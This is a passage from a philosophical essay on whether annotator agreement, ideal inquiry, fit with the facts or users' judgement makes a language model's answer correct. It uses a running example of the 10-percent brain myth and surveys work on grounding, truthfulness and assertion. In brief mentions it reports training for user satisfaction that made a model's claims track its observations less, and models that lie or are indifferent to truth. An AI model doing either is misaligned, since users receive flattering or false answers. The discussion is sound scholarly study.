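This comes to about 14 percentage points for ten annotators and less than half a point for 10,000. The larger sample gives a very precise estimate of how many people believe a myth, but the reward gap stays at about 0.85 in favour of the false answer.

Suppose also that only 2 percent would choose the false answer after an afternoon with the scans. The gap would then be $\ln(2/98)$, about −3.9, and training would strongly favour the true answer. The developer can change the gap from 0.85 to −3.9 only by changing the conditions in which people judge, and the reward model's loss does not show that this is needed. On the long-run view, correctness depends on choices people would have made in other conditions, and most of those choices are missing from the data.

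Some proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, explicitly appeal to idealised judgement. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, to the extent that those wishes agreed. In 2012 Paul Christiano suggested that a system's goal could be defined by what a person would conclude if given enormous amounts of time and computing power to think.

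Both proposals are mainly about what an AI should value, and the idea that considered human judgement makes an answer right is more plausible for values. But nobody can carry out either idealisation in full. A developer has to use an approximation, such as a panel that deliberates for a week, and the definition of the ideal doesn't help them much in deciding whether the panel's verdict resembles the ideal one.

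### Whether a model can take part in inquiry

Catherine Legg's "Peirce and Generative AI", a chapter in a volume of essays on pragmatism (Cambridge University Press, 2026), uses Peirce's theory of signs to assess language models. Peirce distinguished three kinds of sign. Icons resemble what they stand for, as a map does, indices have a real connection with it, as smoke has with fire, and symbols, including most words, work by convention. Legg argues that engineers have captured a form of symbol in language models, but not icons or indices. In her view, the lack of indices leaves the models with no connection with particular things and no accountability to them. Logical structure also does too little to constrain what they produce, because they lack icons. She thinks that grasping truth requires several thinkers who are in touch with one another and with a shared environment, where they act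 and find out what happens.

Eppler and Heil reach a similar conclusion by drawing on Habermas and Brandom. Developers train a model in large batches and leave its parameters unchanged during a conversation, so it doesn't learn from its own practice as people do. To the objection that a model can draw on the earlier part of the conversation, they reply that this doesn't change its internal structure, whereas a person who revises one concept will often adjust others to fit.

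These criticisms apply best to a model that has only learned to continue text. Some models also take in photographs, and a photograph of an apple is an index in Peirce's sense because the apple helped to cause it. Verifiable rewards supply some of the discipline that Legg finds missing. If a proof checker rejects a step, the proof fails however often similar steps appear in the training text. The point about fixed parameters is harder to answer for a model that never trains again after release, though a developer can train the next version on its mistakes.

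Whether models can inquire is separate from whether their answers are correct. On the long-run view, "virtually all" is correct if inquirers would settle on it, whether a neurologist or a model wrote it. Legg's argument matters more for who can carry the inquiry forward. If she is right, many text-only models that agree would add very little to the inquiry.

### Facts that no inquiry could recover

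Most of the past left no trace. The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta uses the example of how many brontosauruses ever lived. Nobody counted them, and most left no fossil, but the number was either odd or even. If a user asks which, and one model answers "odd" and another "even", one of the answers is true. Yet inquiry would never settle on either, so on the long-run view neither is correct.

Millgram (2024) traces this difficulty through the history of pragmatism. If truth is what people can rationally establish, then there are no truths about the lost details of the distant past, though nearly everyone accepts that there are. In his account, the classical pragmatists kept adjusting their commitments to recover one set of facts after another, until they had to combine incompatible approaches. Putnam and the philosopher Hartry Field later made almost the same moves.

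A defender could include in the ideal conditions a witness who was there and counted every brontosaurus. Inquiry would then settle on the right answer, but only because an accurate count matches the number of animals, so it is that number that makes the answer correct. A defender could also deny that there was an exact number, but it is hard to believe that an animal's existence depends on whether it left evidence. Peirce's later view avoids the problem, since nobody seriously investigates whether the total was odd and so nobody needs to hope for agreement about it. But it avoids the problem because it is no longer an account of what makes an answer true.

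Lost facts matter less for training than for the theory. The best reply to the brontosaurus question is that nobody knows and there is no way to find out. That reply is true, and inquiry would also settle on it. A model should therefore give the same reply on both the long-run view and the factual view, though the two views differ on whether a lucky guess of "odd" could be correct.

### Conditions that lead to the truth by definition

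The choice of C causes more trouble, because it comes up for every question. Fennell explains in *Pragmatism and Post-Truth* that ideal conditions have to keep truth distinct from whatever people are now justified in believing, but also keep it within human reach. If C is far beyond anything we could achieve, we have little idea what judges in C would say, and truth is as remote as pragmatists say the correspondence theory makes it. If C is close to present practice, people in C can be wrong, just as people once were when they had good grounds for thinking the earth was flat.

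Requiring that judges in C have all the relevant evidence and make no mistakes doesn't fix this. A mistake here means a false judgement, and evidence is relevant if it bears on what is true. The formula then amounts to the claim that an answer is correct if and only if judges who get it right would endorse it, which is unobjectionable but doesn't explain correctness.

The charge doesn't apply to every subject. Hookway quotes Peirce's remark that calling a Jacqueminot rose red means that it will look red to a normal eye in daylight. We can pick out daylight without first knowing which things are red, and we can identify normal eyes by testing how well people tell colours apart. Some requests to a language model are similar. Whether a retirement toast is touching may well depend on how the guests would respond if they were sober and paying attention, and we can describe those conditions without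 using the word "touching".

For questions about the brain, C is much harder to describe without relying on the facts. We would want the judges to look at scans rather than horoscopes, because brain activity affects scans but not horoscopes. A pragmatist can answer that people don't need a theory of truth to see this, since anyone can check that horoscopes make bad predictions. That fairly describes how we learn which methods to trust, but a prediction is bad because it doesn't match what happens.

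Fennell's own solution does without ideal conditions. He combines William James's idea that beliefs become true through a process with Peirce's demand that doubt have a real reason. On this view, a belief can always become better justified and is always open to revision, but the mere possibility of error is no reason to give it up. This is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to trust the neurologists, but it leaves open what they would be right about.

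Even a perfect choice of C would not show that endorsement grounds correctness. A perfect thermometer reads 20 degrees if and only if the room is at 20 degrees, but the reading does not make the room that temperature. Defenders of the long-run view also need a reason to think that the judges' verdict makes the answer right, as it perhaps does with the toast. Neither Peirce's later writings nor Misak's give such a reason for factual questions.

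### The brain example under better inquiry

On the long-run view, "virtually all" is the correct answer, and the seven annotators would be wrong even if the other three joined them. This is a clear improvement on the agreement view. The long-run view also explains why a developer would replace the ten annotators with ten neurologists. The correct answer stays the same, but the new judges are closer to the conditions under which inquiry would settle the question.

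On this view, a developer who has no expert available can also change the conditions under which annotators vote and see whether the votes change. If annotators abandon "about 10 percent" after reading two studies, their first choice was poor evidence. If they keep it, the developer still has to ask whether the studies were any good.

But the neurologists' answer would survive further inquiry because people do use virtually all of their brains. If most of the brain had been idle, the same neurologists, with the same training and scanners, would have settled on a different answer.

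## The view that correctness is fit with the facts, and training can aim a model at it

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro defines the pious as whatever all the gods love. Socrates asks him whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro chooses the first answer, and his definition fails. If the gods love an act because it is pious, it must already be pious, so their love can't be what makes it pious. This is true even if the gods love every pious act and nothing else.

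The same question applies to annotators. Does their approval make an answer correct, or do they approve of it because it is correct? On the factual view, they approve of it because it is correct, at least when they judge well. One of the three annotators who picked "virtually all" might cite brain scans or a biology class as her reason, but not her own vote. The other seven also have reasons that concern brains, such as a magazine article, but their reasons are bad.

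If approval made an answer correct, an annotator told to pick the correct answer would have no basis for choosing, since neither answer would be correct until people had picked it. She could try to predict what the other nine will choose, but if all ten did that, they would be guessing at one another's guesses and none would be thinking about brains. A film does win a festival's audience award because people voted for it, but even those voters need some basis for choosing besides the votes.

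The factual view needs very little theory of truth. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which proposes standards for AI systems' statements, assumes only that a statement "S" is true if and only if S. Correspondence theorists and deflationists can both accept this assumption.

Fit with the facts is a standard for the answer. Some philosophers add that training can make truth a standard for the model too. A model that gives a false answer would then have made a mistake, as a pupil does, and not just misled people, like a stopped clock.

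### Why a pre-trained model may have no beliefs

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, start from what distinguishes belief from other states that represent the world. Each kind of state has its own standard of correctness, which it must meet to avoid being defective. Truth is the standard for belief but not for imagination. Someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant does nothing wrong by imagining that she is. If she believes it, her belief is defective because it is false, even if it gives her confidence in the kitchen.

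They grant that a language model's internal states may represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. Pre-training adjusts a model until its probabilities for the next token match the text it learns from. A state that helps with this does what it is supposed to do, whether or not it is true. If a third of the relevant web pages repeat the 10 percent figure, a model that never produced it would be a worse model of the text. Even if a model predicts text by building an internal picture of the world, a false picture could serve this purpose better than a true one if it were simpler and predicted the text better.

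When annotators reward truthful answers, training keeps the internal states that contribute to truthfulness, and truth becomes part of their purpose. Hofweber and colleagues think the states can then be beliefs. They say a developer can get the same result by connecting the model to a camera or by choosing its training text because it is true. It isn't enough for the text to happen to be true, because the standard of correctness depends on what the states are for.

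Web text contradicts itself, so a model with only pre-training isn't defective if it sometimes says people use "about 10 percent" of their brains and sometimes "virtually all". Once truth is the standard, a model that believes both figures is mistaken, because they can't both be true. Hofweber and colleagues therefore hold that norms of logical consistency apply to models trained for truthfulness but not, in general, to models with only pre-training.

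They also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes something. (InstructGPT's developers had no way to infer what their model believed.) One asks the model whether $p$ is the case and compares the probabilities of its possible replies:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of assenting replies, such as "yes" and "indeed", and $ds(p)$ is the total probability of dissenting ones. Suppose the question is whether people use about 10 percent of their brains, and the model gives 0.6 to assent, 0.2 to dissent and 0.2 to evasive replies. Its degree of belief is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The measure fails for a model that can lie. It also yields a number for a model that has only been pre-trained, so it can't show that a model has beliefs.

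Hofweber and colleagues concede that feedback may connect a model only to what annotators believe to be true, and that this connection may be too weak to make truth the standard. They reply that perception raises a similar question, since our eyes may connect us only to how things look, and they leave the matter open. The comparison is limited, because a person who doubts her eyes can walk around the object or touch it, but in the basic method of training nothing else in the feedback corrects the annotators. Still, what annotators believe often depends on the facts. They believe Paris is the capital of France because it is, so a model that learns from them is indirectly connected to France.

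### What training selects a state to do

Hofweber and colleagues say more work is needed on how a state acquires truth as its standard. In a paper published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière offer an account that could help, although they ask whether a model's internal states can be about the world at all, independently of how people interpret them. For a state to be about the world, they say, it must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. It must also have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

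A trait's selected function is what it is supposed to do, which is whatever explains why the trait was kept. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals to survive. A heart therefore malfunctions if it stops pumping, but not if it pumps well in silence. Learning can also select, by keeping whatever works. Functions make error possible. Some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, and certain drawings make them respond to an edge that isn't there. Because the neurons have this function, the response is a mistake rather than just another thing that makes them fire.

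Language models meet the first condition indirectly. The world affects what people write, so their text carries information about it, and a model that learns from the text acquires some of that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium. Their thoughts still refer to it, even though they depend on what others have said.

The second condition is harder to meet, because a language model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and success at that is measured against text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this task the model's proximate function and distinguish it from the ultimate functions that prediction can serve. When a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it has chosen a likely token and also produced a true sentence. Training may have kept the internal states that produced this output because they lead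 to true sentences.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument for such functions concerns post-training, which includes human feedback. They imagine a developer training a model on the choices of judges who compare answers only by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. The training keeps internal states that carry information about the world, because that information makes the preferred answers more likely. Whether those states succeed then depends on how things are, not only on patterns in text. A model that often makes things up can still have states with this function, just as eyes that are subject to illusions still have the function of seeing. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the claim to subjects where the training emphasised accuracy, although they think helpfulness also involves the world, since advice on mending a tap helps only if the tap stops dripping.

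Real feedback may reward things other than truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that when one experiment trained a model for users' immediate satisfaction, the association between what the model had observed and what it claimed fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the argument from post-training requires only that feedback can select for truth, as it would if the judges knew the answers and chose by accuracy.

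The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that models are already impressive before fine-tuning, so it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether their states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is has little to do with whether its states have meaning. Simple organisms have states that are about their surroundings, while a complicated machine might have none. This seems right, since a brief stage of training can change what a state is for without adding much to what the system can do.

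Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT only on records of moves in the board game Othello, and it developed internal states that encode which pieces belong to which player. When researchers altered those states to flip one piece, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. However, Othello has fixed rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect such cases only in limited areas of ordinary language.

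Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a match between a model's internal states and the world is not enough for those states to represent the world. In some models, the states for "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" differ from one another in roughly the same pattern as the colours do. This match could be a coincidence, or a by-product of how people use colour words. It counts towards representing colours only if the model exploits the match and doing so explains the model's success at some task. Williams also thinks pre-training does not select against false outputs as such, whereas human feedback can select for outputs that track the truth. This favours the argument from post-training over the one from pre-training.

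Correctness depends on a model's history in this account, so giving the model a camera isn't enough either. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Training sets a standard for matching, but they doubt that it gives the model's states the function of tracking anything beyond the pictures and captions. Hofweber and colleagues are more optimistic about cameras, on the assumption that perception has the function of being accurate.

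According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, if a network's random starting values happened to equal those of a trained model, the network's states would be about nothing, because no training had selected them. Yet it would give the same answers as the trained model, and readers could learn just as much from them. So whether a model's states have truth as their standard is a separate question from whether its sentences, as readers understand them, are true.

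### Whether a model only borrows its link to the world

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training selects a model's internal states but asks what it selects them for. The theory of selected functions works well for a frog that catches flies. A frog whose detector fires at shadows or pellets goes hungry, so the flies themselves affect which detectors survive. In human feedback, a person reads some text and judges it by her own beliefs, and only a number reaches the model. On Cojocariu's account, this selects for text that satisfies people who are in touch with the world, so the model is connected to the world only through them.

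He also sees a difference in causes. The frog's detector stops firing if the fly leaves, but a model can learn the word "fire" with no fire present. He imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their use of words like "outside" and "heavy" soon changes, because going outside can kill them and everything weighs less. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until developers retrain it on text the settlers wrote.

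Coelho Mollo and Millière don't address Cojocariu's criticism in their 2026 blog post about their paper, but the paper contains part of an answer. The uranium example suggests that a state can be about something even if it came to be about that thing through dependence on other people.

Cojocariu's objection requires a system both to have a stake in getting things right and to be in contact with what it represents. The example of a sniffer dog helps to separate these requirements. Handlers reward the dog for sitting next to suitcases that contain explosives. The dog has no stake in explosives, and people decide when it gets a treat, but its response to the smell still has the function of detecting them. So selection by human approval can produce a function that concerns the world. But the dog smells the explosives, and a text-only model has no comparable contact with what it represents, so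 the requirement of contact is the more serious part of the objection.

The Mars example doesn't settle whether contact is necessary. The model's advice is bad because it is about going outside, where the settlers can't breathe. If an astronaut gets no news for a year, their beliefs about prices on Earth don't change when the prices do, but they are still beliefs about prices, and some are now false. The model can't detect its mistake either, but that doesn't mean its advice has no subject matter.

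Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that an account of what a model's states are about doesn't tell us whether the system has any current means of detecting and repairing a new error. Web search or running a program can provide such a means for some tasks. Training on old text may preserve the results of people's past corrections, but it can't give the system a way to detect and repair new errors.

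Some positions fall between the two sides. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee 2026) allows that models may refer to things in a derivative way that depends on human language. A model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, for example, without perceiving or remembering either. According to Reynolds, Ruyant thinks such systems represent a class of appropriate text and not the world. Others deny that a model's outputs have any meaning of their own.

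If Cojocariu or Ruyant is right, the factual view's claim about the model fails, at least for text-only models. Its claim about answers would still hold, since "about 10 percent" is false even if a parrot says it.

### A standard for statements and the people who would apply it

Evans and colleagues propose judging models by truthfulness, which doesn't require knowing what a model believes. They call a system truthful if it (almost) only states what is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. They prefer truthfulness partly because a developer who profits from a falsehood could train a system to believe it, and the system would then be honest in stating it. Training on the seven votes might accidentally lead a model to believe the 10 percent figure, and the model would then be honest, but not truthful, in repeating it.

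No system can avoid every falsehood, so Evans and colleagues propose that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. In one test they suggest, evaluators with access to all the known information score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and a group of benchmark AI systems scores it too. If both scores fall below a set threshold, the statement is negligent.

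Suppose the threshold is 0.3. Evaluators who consult neurologists might give "about 10 percent" a score of 0.01, and the benchmark systems might give it 0.05. The answer is then a negligent falsehood, no matter how many users liked it. If every AI system of the time had learned the myth, the benchmark score might be 0.8, and the answer would not count as negligent under the test, though it would still be false.

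What a statement means depends partly on how listeners understand it. Evans and colleagues give the example of "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest in volume. They would weight each reading by how likely listeners are to take it that way. Once the reading is fixed, the statement's truth doesn't depend on whether it pleases listeners.

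The standard would need institutions to apply it. Certification bodies could test systems before release, and adjudication bodies could rule on statements that someone challenges afterwards. Industry could set up these bodies itself, or governments could require them by law. The evaluators might be a small panel of experts, a large open group like Wikipedia's editors, or people working closely with AI systems. Most statements would get only an automatic check that predicts what a full investigation would find. Expert panels, or juries with time to study the question, could investigate the few that need more.

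Some questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment, are too disputed for a verdict. Evans and colleagues suggest penalising overconfident answers to these questions and allowing cautious ones. They would let a system say that the Earth seems flat to it if it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

They also worry that, under their own proposal, political interests could take control of the evaluators and use them for censorship or propaganda, and that official verdicts could become dogma. Evaluators also need to understand a topic at least as well as the systems they judge. Evans and colleagues thought this was not a problem in 2021, when groups of human experts could outperform AI on almost all questions, but they expected it to become one.

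### The objection that the standard is human judgement again

These evaluators are all people, or AI systems that people have chosen to trust. A critic can say that Evans and colleagues have only replaced ten contractors with a better-funded panel, and that correctness still consists in somebody's approval. A reader might even take their name for the panel's work, the "ground truth process", to mean that the panel creates the truth it reports.

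On the factual view, facts about the brain determine which answer is correct, and the panel's verdict is evidence of those facts. Evans and colleagues also treat evaluators' verdicts as evidence. They want evaluators to mark many judgements as provisional and to keep reviewing them. If a system was penalised for a statement that later turns out to be true, they suggest cancelling the penalty where possible. That makes sense only if the statement was already true when the evaluators judged it false. If their verdict determined what was correct, the statement would have been false until they changed their minds, and the penalty would have been deserved.

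Reynolds gives an example of two identical claims with different evidence but the same ground for correctness. A laboratory reports that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead, based on a reading from a calibrated instrument, and logs and later checks could expose an error. A text-only model produces the same sentence because such numbers are common in lab reports. Both sentences are true if and only if the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead, but they differ in how an error could be discovered.

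Whether approval is the ground of correctness or only evidence of it affects how a developer should treat a conflict between approval and the facts. The critic may reply, as Rorty would, that the distinction makes no difference in practice, because people only ever have evidence. But suppose nine out of ten annotators approve of a program written by a model, and it crashes when run. If approval is evidence, the crash outweighs all nine votes, whereas if approval were the ground, the crash would matter only so far as it changed the annotators' minds. An automatic test can also be wrong, since people make mistakes when writing tests, and a developer who suspects this will look at what the program actually does.

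People set part of the standard for a program, because it is correct only if it does what someone wanted. Whether it does that is a question of fact. The same is true of many practical requests, such as those for directions or recipes, so the factual view covers more than statements of fact, though it still helps little in judging a story about a frog.

### False answers and malfunctions

On the factual view, "about 10 percent" is incorrect, and it would be even if all ten annotators had chosen it or every future inquirer accepted it. The three who chose "virtually all" were right, but their answer would have been just as correct if no one had chosen it.

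Whether the model has also made a mistake depends on its training history. Suppose annotators chose for accuracy and usually chose well on other questions, so that training kept certain states because they carry information about the world. The false answer about the brain is then a malfunction of those states, like a frog's strike at a pellet. Feedback on the brain question alone couldn't have given them the function of carrying information, since it rewarded a falsehood. If training instead kept the states only because their outputs pleased annotators, they did what they were selected to do when they produced "about 10 percent", though the user still received a false answer.

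## The view that only people hold the standard, and models do not answer to it

On the users' view, only people can make mistakes in the sense of breaking a rule that applies to them. When a model tells a user that people use about 10 percent of their brains, the user may call this a mistake, and the answer can be wrong, but the model hasn't broken any rule that applied to it. People bring a standard of correctness to the answer, apply it, and take responsibility for what they do with the result. If so, the agreement view misdescribes its subject, because an agreement needs at least two parties and only people are parties when people and models "agree" about the brain.

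### Fenoglio on communication with one responsible side

Fenoglio (2026) sets out this view at length in *Asymmetric Communication*. He places everything to do with correctness on the reader's side, though he grants that people and models communicate. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that communication is complete once the receiver interprets what the sender produced, whatever went on in the sender's mind, and Elena Esposito extended the idea to algorithms. A model's text can therefore inform or surprise a reader even if the model understands nothing.

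He gives three conditions. First, only the receiver enforces correctness, by judging whether an answer is accurate or relevant. Second, only people are accountable, so the consequences of a bad answer fall on those who endorsed it or put the system to use. Third, an answer has practical standing only through what people do with it, so it has none if nobody reads it, and if someone reads and rejects it, it counts only as a rejected claim.

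Suppose a teacher reads a model's claim that people use "about 10 percent" of their brains and repeats it in class. If a pupil who has heard of brain scans objects, the teacher has to defend the figure or withdraw it. She may have a complaint against the developer, but she can't pass responsibility for what she said to the model. In Brandom's terms, only the teacher and the pupil keep score.

Fenoglio says RLHF records some of people's evaluations and feeds them back as a training signal. In his view, the model then produces what evaluators preferred without adopting their reasons, because there is nowhere inside it for reasons to be. The brain example partly supports his view. An annotator may have chosen "virtually all" because of brain scans, but the reward model received only her choice. However, his stronger claim, that the model has no place for reasons, doesn't follow from the training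 method. The model's training text includes articles that give the same reasons, and nothing in the method stops the model from drawing on them.

### Why better models would make no difference

Fenoglio takes his main argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules, as the philosopher Saul Kripke interpreted them. In Kripke's example, someone has only added numbers below 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If she is asked to add 68 and 57, her past answers don't settle whether she should say 125 or 5. Kripke argued that nothing else about her settles it either if we consider her alone, and that we can speak of a right answer only because she belongs to a community that would correct her.

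If no fact about an isolated person shows that she is following a rule, then no fact about an isolated model does. Fenoglio concludes that the test for taking part in a practice is "not behavioral but positional". To make a commitment, a speaker must occupy a place in the practice where others can challenge and penalise her, and where she bears the consequences of losing her entitlement to a claim. Similarly, a clerk who drafts flawless judgments becomes a judge only when someone appoints her.

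This is why he isn't persuaded by experiments in which models report on their own internal states with some success. He accepts the results but treats them as facts about causes. He thinks more capable models only make people more likely to forget that the models have no standing.

Fenoglio leaves open whether artificial systems could gain standing through future institutions, and rules out only that a machine could gain it "from its own side". It's hard to say what such an institution would need. It might keep a register of models, publish their retractions, and bar a model from giving medical advice after too many errors. Users already challenge models and developers already withdraw them, but standing may also require withdrawal to be a consequence for the model, as losing a licence is for a doctor. Fenoglio doesn't say what would make it one.

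### Content that people have already tied to the world

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, support the users' view by comparing two routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person can interpret what others have written, and she can also look at the world herself. A model turns her question into tokens and produces more tokens, which a person then interprets, and no step in this route corresponds to looking. They conclude that models bypass the problem of connecting words with things, rather than solve it, by using content that people have already connected.

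Their test for a good output compares it with what people could know. For a person in situation $h$, $P_{\mathrm{human}}(h)$ is the set of claims that someone suitably well informed could draw from reliable content, and $P_{\mathrm{AI}}(h)$ is the set of claims that a reader finds in the model's output. The output is sound if

$$P_{\mathrm{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\mathrm{human}}(h)$$

Every claim in the output is one that the informed person could also have reached, and any claim she could not have reached is a hallucination.

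Floridi and colleagues define truth separately, as holding in the actual world, so this is not a definition of correctness in terms of people. If every reliable source repeated the 10 percent figure, a model that repeated it would be sound even though its answer was false. A model could also hallucinate a claim that happens to be true.

This argument explains where a model's content comes from, but it doesn't show that the model can't take part in a conversation, since people also get most of what they know from others.

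### Whether words need a speaker who means them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the much stronger claim in their title, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. In their main example, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to mean the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think her statement is still false, because she meant the animal. If a speaker's intention fixes what "bat" means, and a model has no intentions, then nothing fixes what the word means in its output.

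Some defenders of this view argue that a model can't have even the unspoken intentions of an ordinary speaker. Their reasons are that it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the word means the animal or the equipment, and that its training concerns only which tokens follow which. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a word starts with the same numbers in every context, but each later layer of the network adjusts them to the context. They also warn that a model trained to predict tokens may do more than predict them. These points weaken both arguments, though they don't prove that models have intentions.

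Other philosophers deny that intentions are necessary. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine someone who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Gödel proved it, so she has said something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. The name refers to Peano because of its history of use, and its uses in a model's training text share that same history. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a speaker must at least intend to use the name as others did. Kripke illustrated this with a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. Among the replies that Millière and Buckner survey, Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of this intention because it makes the model continue existing patterns of use, and Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough.

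The outcome of this debate matters less for correctness than one might expect. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. A passer-by gives the trail a meaning by pretending that someone wrote it. They call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn from it. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the output is that a bat can, she will assume that "bat" stands for the animal, since otherwise the answer would be irrelevant, and she may gain a true belief. Similarly, a user who reads "about 10 percent" in the ordinary way will gain a false belief.

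### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that "bullshit" describes ChatGPT better than "hallucination", which suggests a system trying and failing to perceive the world. They distinguished hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which doesn't. They held that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

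Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, suggests that even "bullshitter" may be too charitable a term for current models. A human bullshitter knows that truth matters to what people assert and disregards it, but Almotahari doubts that current models know this. He also argues that they can't assert anything, in the sense of giving their word. A cooperative speaker shows respect by taking account of what the listener wants from the conversation, and in a joint activity people owe that kind of respect in return. Someone who walks away while another person is mid-sentence owes an apology or an explanation, but a user who closes the browser tab while a model is answering owes nothing. Almotahari infers that the model never showed the user that respect.

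Almotahari's argument is ingenious, but it infers what models can do from what people owe them. He suggests that people owe this respect only to those whom disrespect could harm. A system that can't be harmed might still keep close track of what a user needs, but Almotahari would say that this attention isn't respect. He acknowledges that his use of "assertion" is partly a choice of terminology.

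Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who think that machines can assert, argue that airport passengers learn their gate number in the same way whether an employee or a computer announces it. On Almotahari's view, they can also learn it from the computer, but perhaps as they learn the time from a clock. Either way, the announcement is wrong if the plane is at another gate.

Indifference to truth also comes in degrees, and training affects it, as the *Machine Bullshit* experiment found. If one kind of training can weaken the link between what a model has observed and what it claims, another may strengthen it. Indifference may therefore depend more on the training signal than on what models are.

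Researchers can also test whether a model grasps what assertion requires of a speaker. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, a puzzle that philosophers call Moore's paradox. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models 200 sentences of this form. Overall, the models found them more sensible than contradictions and less sensible than ordinary sentences, as people do. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the models accepted such sentences more often, by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and 40 without it.

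These results suggest that the models have some grasp of the difference between asserting and reciting. But Zheng and colleagues also compared what each model would say in a given situation with what it inferred when someone else spoke, and the two did not match. In their written reasoning, the models often applied a remembered rule, and some named Moore in more than 89 percent of cases. The team concludes that the models had learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. This supports Almotahari's doubt about current models, but a later model could do better on the same test.

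### Davidson's two speakers and a shared world

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a different reason for thinking that meaning requires other people. Martin Montminy discusses Davidson's claim that a Robinson Crusoe who had been alone all his life would have no language or thoughts, because nothing would determine what in the world he was responding to. Suppose he makes the same noise whenever he sees an apple. He could be responding to the apple, the light it reflects or the pattern on his retina, since all three are present each time. If a second person responds to both the apple and Crusoe's noise, the apple is the cause their responses share.

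Davidson called this triangulation. In *Triangulation Triangulated*, Ludwig distinguishes this use of the idea from another, Davidson's argument that we can have the concept of objective truth only by communicating with another speaker. Roughly, two people who respond differently to the same apple have a reason to think that someone is wrong, but a creature that has always been alone has nothing to compare its responses with.

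A text-only model is a poor candidate for the second speaker. If a user tells it about the apple on her desk, she responds to both the apple and the model's words, but the model responds only to her words and can't check the colour she gives against the apple. A defender could reply that the people who wrote the training text did triangulate, and that the Crusoe of the novel keeps his language on the island because he once lived among others. But Crusoe took part in such exchanges himself, while the model has only a record of other people's.

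With a camera, the model can respond to the apple as well as to the user. It might describe the apple as green, and she might look again and find that her red desk lamp had misled her. The causal part of the triangle is then complete, but Davidson also thought that a believer must grasp that a belief can be mistaken. Whether a model grasps that is a further question, which evidence could help answer.

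Davidson's work also counts against the idea that an answer could be true "for the model". Beatrice Fazi proposes that language models synthesise self-enclosed worlds, and *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* uses Davidson's criticism of separate conceptual schemes to argue against her. If there are no such worlds, a model's sentences about brains can only be about the brains that people have.

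### Leighton on taking part by degrees

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks that most arguments of this kind prove less than they seem to. Each theory of meaning emphasises some condition, such as having the right intentions or causal contact with things. When a theorist requires that condition for using language at all, models fail "by definitional fiat". The requirement often excludes people too. For example, a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without intending anyone to recognise her intentions. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, finds five standard positions in the debate, which differ partly on whether feedback training matters for having semantics.

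Leighton starts instead from what the parties accept. If a user asks what Paris is known for and then explains that she meant Paris, Texas, a model can apologise and tell her about the town's replica Eiffel Tower. He calls such a system norm-sensitive because it responds to what she said and repairs the misunderstanding. A norm-responsible speaker also recognises a claim as her own and accepts that she must answer for it. A model that has named Sydney as the capital of Australia will accept a correction to Canberra, but it may repeat the error in the next conversation. Leighton therefore agrees with Fenoglio that responsibility stays with developers, deployers and users, but he holds that models do take part in a limited way.

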